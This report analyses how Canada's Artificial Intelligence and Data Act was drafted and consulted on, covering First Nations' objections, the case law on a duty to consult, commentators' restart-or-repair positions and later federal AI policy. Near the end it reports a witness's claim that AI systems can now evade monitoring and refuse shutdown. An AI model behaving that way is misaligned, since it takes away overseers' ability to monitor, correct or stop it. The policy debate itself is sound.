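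Cabinet would appoint the Commission's five members, and officials expect setting it up to take about 18 months, the Saskatchewan radio station CJME reported. This is the Dais's second-best option, more independent than an ISED official but with no parliamentary vote on the appointments. For privacy it would be a step backwards, because the Commission would replace an officer of Parliament. *Canada’s Digital Super-Regulator* (Geist, 2026) calls that "a serious downgrade in independence". *OpenMedia to CHPC* (Schuler) reports that OpenMedia, which signed the joint package, asked the heritage committee in November 2026 to strengthen the Commission's independence.

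Only some AI systems would fall under the Commission. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) covers publicly available chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapy, if they have enough users or cabinet designates them. Their operators would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and interrupt a conversation to direct a suicidal user to human help. The hiring software in the earlier examples would not count as a chatbot. Bill C-36 might cover some employers' use of such software, because it would require organisations to be open about automated decisions that significantly affect people. That is a much lighter duty than AIDA's requirement to find and reduce bias.

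## Who was consulted, and should the bill have been repaired or restarted?

Lévesque also objected to how the government wrote AIDA. Speaking only for herself in her June 2025 interview with Lima-Strong, she said the government had added AI rules to a privacy bill at the last minute. This left people little time to comment, and it was awkward for anyone who supported one half of Bill C-27 and opposed the other. She considered the lack of consultation one of AIDA's biggest problems, and singled out the failure to consult Indigenous peoples.

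She was right about the late addition, since the bill's 2020 predecessor had covered privacy but not AI. Members of Parliament had one chance to treat the two halves separately, when the Speaker allowed a second-reading vote on AIDA alone. The results of the two votes that day were so similar that few members seem to have voted differently on the two halves. The separate vote was of little use to a group outside Parliament that wanted the privacy reforms soon and the AI part withdrawn.

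### Who took part, and when

The government consulted people mostly before it had an AI bill or after it had finished drafting one. Between June and September 2018, ISED held 30 roundtables on digital and data policy with 580 participants. It listed Indigenous peoples, business leaders, academics and provincial governments among them. The roundtables led to the Digital Charter, the 2019 statement of principles that gave Bill C-27 its formal name. They took place four years before any federal bill dealt with AI, so participants could not have commented on what counts as a high-impact system or who should enforce the rules.

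After tabling Bill C-27, ISED held more than 300 invitation-only meetings about it. Andrew Clement, who later signed the joint package, counted only nine with civil society. The meetings could have influenced the minister's amendments, but they came too late to address the complaint that the government drafted AIDA without outside advice. The total also overstates how much discussion AIDA received, because the meetings were about the bill as a whole.

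The parliamentary hearings were more open. Attard-Frost (2025), in *The Death of Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, counts 137 witnesses and 113 written briefs. She argues that the hearings came too late to repair the damage, because government records show that AIDA was developed mainly in private with a select group of industry representatives. Unions and artists' groups were among those who told INDU that the bill did not protect them. The Canadian Labour Congress wanted the law "reconceived" around human, labour and privacy rights, which is hard to do by amending individual clauses.

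The government consulted Lévesque on the bill, but it is unclear when. On her CV, she lists the bill in the same 2022 entry as the Digital Charter and a code of practice on generative AI. ISED did not consult on that code until the summer of 2023, so the date cannot be right for everything in the entry, and her advice on AIDA may have come after the bill was tabled. If it came before, she was a small exception to the joint package's statement that the government had held no meaningful consultation outside the AI industry. Consulting one academic would not have met her own standard, since she said in the interview that consultation should reach beyond "academics like myself in the ivory tower" to people in prisons and mental health institutions, on whom, she said, such systems are always tested first.

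Hearings and written briefs tend to favour organisations with staff and money. Citizens' assemblies and juries are one alternative, particularly if the government pays people to take part.

### What the Assembly of First Nations said

Balsillie and colleagues called the lack of meaningful consultation with Indigenous peoples the "most troubling aspect" of the government's failure to consult. They quoted the Assembly of First Nations (AFN), which represents First Nations nationally and told INDU that the process was flawed because there had been "no Nation-to-Nation consultation". Such consultation means talks between governments, so an invitation to submit a brief alongside companies and charities does not count.

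The AFN also objected to the bill's content. It argued that First Nations have a right to data sovereignty, meaning authority over data about their people and communities. It worried that AI would worsen racial profiling, criticised the lack of an independent commissioner, and found the exemption for the military and intelligence agencies "chilling". According to Attard-Frost, the AFN also warned that the failure to consult would probably lead to a lawsuit. Fenwick McKelvey, a communications scholar, signed the joint package only "reluctantly", partly because of the AFN's concerns.

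Data sovereignty did not fit easily into AIDA. A company might, for example, train a voice model on recordings of elders speaking an Indigenous language, then sell it without the community's agreement. The community would lose control of something it values, but perhaps no individual would suffer injury, property damage or economic loss, the only harms AIDA covered. If the drafters had consulted First Nations, they would probably have heard about this problem before they settled its definition of harm.

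The package also cited a federal action plan that committed several departments to support Indigenous data sovereignty through "legislative, regulatory and policy options". The government published the plan in June 2023, a year after tabling AIDA, so it is of little use in judging the original drafting. It gives stronger grounds for criticizing the November 2023 amendments, which did not mention Indigenous data sovereignty.

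### Was there a legal duty to consult?

Lévesque told Lima-Strong that there was "arguably" a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples about AIDA, and "certainly" a duty under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

The constitutional duty to consult comes from section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982, which protects Aboriginal and treaty rights. In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that government must consult when it knows that such a right may exist and is considering a step that could harm it. A typical example is a permit to log land that a First Nation claims.

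The Court considered whether this duty extends to making laws in *Mikisew Cree First Nation v. Canada* (2018). The Mikisew Cree, who have treaty rights to hunt, trap and fish, argued that ministers should have consulted them before introducing two bills in 2012 that weakened federal environmental protection. All nine judges dismissed the case because the Federal Court had no jurisdiction to hear it. Seven of them also held that ministers have no duty to consult while developing legislation, largely because they did not want courts to supervise how Parliament makes law. The other two thought the duty applied.

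The word "arguably" therefore overstates the legal support for the position Lévesque described. Two Supreme Court judges have taken that position, but the majority rejected it four years before the government tabled AIDA, and the lawsuit the AFN foresaw would have faced the same precedent.

The constitutional argument would have been stronger once cabinet started writing regulations. Justice Karakatsanis, writing for three of the seven judges, noted that her reasoning did not cover regulations, because the executive, not Parliament, makes them. Since AIDA left so much to regulations, cabinet might have had to consult First Nations about some of them. A First Nation would still have had to show that a particular regulation could affect a section 35 right. A claim based on control over data would have been new.

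The UN Declaration gives her second claim more support. Under Article 19, states shall consult Indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws that may affect them. Canada's UN Declaration Act became law in June 2021, a year before AIDA was tabled. Section 5 requires the government, "in consultation and cooperation with Indigenous peoples", to take all measures necessary to make federal laws consistent with the Declaration. Section 5 doesn't specify what should happen when a minister tables a bill without consulting them.

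Courts have since given the Declaration more weight:

- In February 2024, in a case about Indigenous child welfare, the Supreme Court said that the 2021 Act had incorporated the Declaration into Canadian law.
- In February 2025, in *Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*, the Federal Court held that the federal nuclear regulator should have considered the Declaration when it assessed consultation over a waste site. The company appealed.
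- In December 2025, in *Gitxaala v. British Columbia*, a majority of the province's Court of Appeal held that courts can decide whether provincial laws are consistent with the Declaration, under a provincial statute similar to the federal one.

None of these decisions overturned *Mikisew Cree* or required a federal minister to consult before tabling a bill. Lévesque had good grounds for saying the government had a duty under the Declaration, but it is much less clear that anyone could have enforced that duty against AIDA in court.

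### Would a perfect process have produced an acceptable bill?

In the same 2025 interview, Vass Bednar asked whether people would have accepted AIDA if it had come out of an ideal consultation. She suggested that publishing a proposal and consulting on it can be more productive than starting from nothing. She said Canada was often at four out of ten on technology policy and sometimes missed the chance to reach seven because people were holding out for ten. Renee Black, the third guest, agreed that a government could consult on a draft, but said that bills had become politicised because of too little consultation.

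Lévesque replied that consulting Indigenous peoples is an obligation, not a choice. Playing "devil's advocate", she then acknowledged that the government had been working to short timelines and that rushing something is sometimes "maybe arguably better than doing nothing". She added that this did not fully justify what had happened. In the joint package 15 months earlier, she and her co-signatories had been much harsher, blaming the government's "ill-advised rush" to be among the first to legislate. But because she said she was playing devil's advocate, her later remark is weak evidence that she had changed her mind.

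Bednar was right that process and content are separate. A government could consult everyone and still leave the main rules to cabinet, or write a clear law without consulting anyone. But outside advice did improve AIDA's text, because requests for clarity led to the minister's list of high-impact classes. The list came 17 months after the bill was tabled, and ISED could have asked the same people before drafting the bill. A better text would not have fully answered the AFN's objection, which was partly about who has the authority to make decisions about First Nations' data.

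Lévesque also saw something positive in AIDA's failure. The government had suffered politically for not consulting and now had a chance to do better, so in one sense "the democratic process worked". Attard-Frost was less hopeful and thought AI regulation in Canada now faced an uncertain future. She blamed the bill's failure on its unclear requirements, limited public participation and a collapsing government, and judged the amendments "too little too late". Both accounts are plausible, but prorogation also ended about 25 other bills. Poor consultation probably helped keep AIDA in committee for so long, though nobody can show that a better process would have got it through in time.

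### Restart, repair or pass

Commentators who agreed about AIDA's faults often disagreed about what INDU should do with the bill. AI Governance & Safety Canada's *Feedback on the Minister's amendments and updated recommendations* (2024) was dated 1 March, the same day as the joint package, but urged the committee not to give up on the bill. Alexandre Shee, a lawyer and executive at an AI company, also told INDU to pass it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that worries about the cost of regulation, used its *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* to advise Canada to abandon it.

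| Commentator | First choice | Conditions or second choice | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balsillie and colleagues | Take AIDA out of Bill C-27, consult and redraft | Amend it and review it regularly | Human rights and the influence of industry |
| AI Governance & Safety Canada | Pass an amended bill soon | Five further changes | Dangerous AI arriving before any law |
| Shee | Pass an amended bill | Disclosure of how companies collect and label data | Abuse of the workers who prepare data |
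| ITIF | Start over | Narrower classes, with exceptions for harmless systems | Costs to companies and slower adoption of AI |

Lévesque and ITIF therefore had the same first choice for nearly opposite reasons. The joint package called for a new bill that protected people better, while ITIF thought that existing laws already dealt with most of the harm. The government's companion document had cited an Amazon hiring tool that marked down women. According to ITIF, Amazon's recruiters never used the tool to evaluate applicants, and the company found the bias in testing and dropped the project without any AI law. This is a fair criticism of the example, but other companies might not test their tools as carefully, and AIDA would have required them to.

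ITIF was more persuasive about the breadth of the amended bill. It imagined a family-owned phone repair shop that uses AI to decide which customers to serve first, based on which spare parts are in stock. Because the second class covered the order in which people receive services, the shop's system could have been high-impact, like one that prices life insurance. The EU AI Act covers only essential services and has exceptions for low-risk uses.

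AI Governance & Safety Canada agreed with the joint package on several points, including the conflict of interest inside ISED and the need to end the national security exemption. It disagreed about delay, arguing that with companies racing to build AI smarter than humans, Canadians "do not have the luxury of waiting for another bill". It also wanted the commissioner to write regulations, under parliamentary oversight, because it considered cabinet too slow and too political. This change would have addressed Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau's worry about political interference but not the one about democratic approval.

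Shee's main concern was collecting and labelling data, which he said makes up 80% of the work in AI. He described a 15-year-old in Pakistan who did such tasks for as little as one cent each. Shee wanted companies to disclose how they obtain this labour, as Canada's 2023 law on forced and child labour requires for other supply chains. Parliament could have added a rule like this without rewriting the bill.

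The joint package's second choice was more ambitious. It would have required the commissioner to hold public hearings on the effects of AI, and a parliamentary committee to review the Act within a year of the review clause coming into force and every three years after that. The minister would have had 90 days to answer each report, with a plan to fix any problems it identified. The signatories compared AIDA to an aircraft unfit to fly, which would at least need a toolkit for mid-air repairs. However, these amendments did not specifically provide for consulting Indigenous peoples. The signatories considered the failure to consult them the most troubling, but the package left it among its "outstanding issues".

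Whether to restart the bill depended mainly on how soon a better one would follow. If Parliament had passed Bill C-27 at the end of 2024, the duties would have taken effect around the end of 2026 under ISED's two-year timetable for regulations. Canadians would therefore have lost fairly little protection if a new bill had followed promptly.

### Lévesque's forecast and what followed

In June 2025 Lévesque expected "some form of 2.0 attempt at AI regulation". She thought a standalone AI bill would "probably be best", and that the government should consult properly before introducing it.

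This time the government consulted first. In September 2025 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, launched a 30-day national consultation in which more than 11,000 people took part, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* (2026). He also appointed a task force of 28 members, according to DLA Piper (2026). The consultation was much larger than the 2018 roundtables, but it lasted only a month and concerned a national strategy rather than a draft law.

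Prime Minister Mark Carney released the strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. According to Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), the strategy announced no new omnibus AI statute and set out a more targeted approach. Geist (2026) wrote that the government had "no plans for AI-specific regulation" and would rely on updated privacy rules. *Legislative, regulatory changes are coming* (Schmitz, 2026) reported that the strategy does promise new legislation over the next five years. Lawyers interviewed in Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* expected the government to add AI rules to other laws rather than revive AIDA.

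At the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) on 15 June, Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc Québécois member, asked Solomon whether he planned an AI bill like Part 3 of Bill C-27. The committee's *Evidence* (2026) records that Solomon replied with the strategy's targets for jobs and adoption. When Ste-Marie pressed him about protecting artists, he mentioned the Safe Social Media Act and Bill C-36, the privacy bill he had tabled that day.

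Solomon said the privacy bill's rules on automated decisions would cover mortgages and jobs. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports that the bill is not expected to take effect until about 2030, so the rules would not help a rejected job applicant soon.

Lévesque's forecast was therefore partly right, since the government returned to AI regulation, but piecemeal. Privacy now has its own bill, as she had hoped, while the new chatbot rules are part of a bill about social media. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a standalone AI bill. When reporters asked Solomon in September whether Canada was leading on AI safety, he again pointed to domestic legislation, including the chatbot rules, and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’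 partners on AI safety*, 2026).

Parliament has meanwhile continued to discuss broader rules. In March 2026, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) began hearings for a study of AI in Canada's strategic industries, including its regulation. At the first hearing, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance & Safety Canada said that the capabilities he had warned about during the AIDA debate, such as evading monitoring and refusing shutdown, had now arrived. He repeated his call to outlaw them and went well beyond anything in AIDA by asking for an immediate moratorium on the latest AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

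A second House committee has been studying AI and its regulation since 2025, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2025). The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology is examining AI's social impact, including data governance and sovereignty, and must submit its final report by 31 December 2026.
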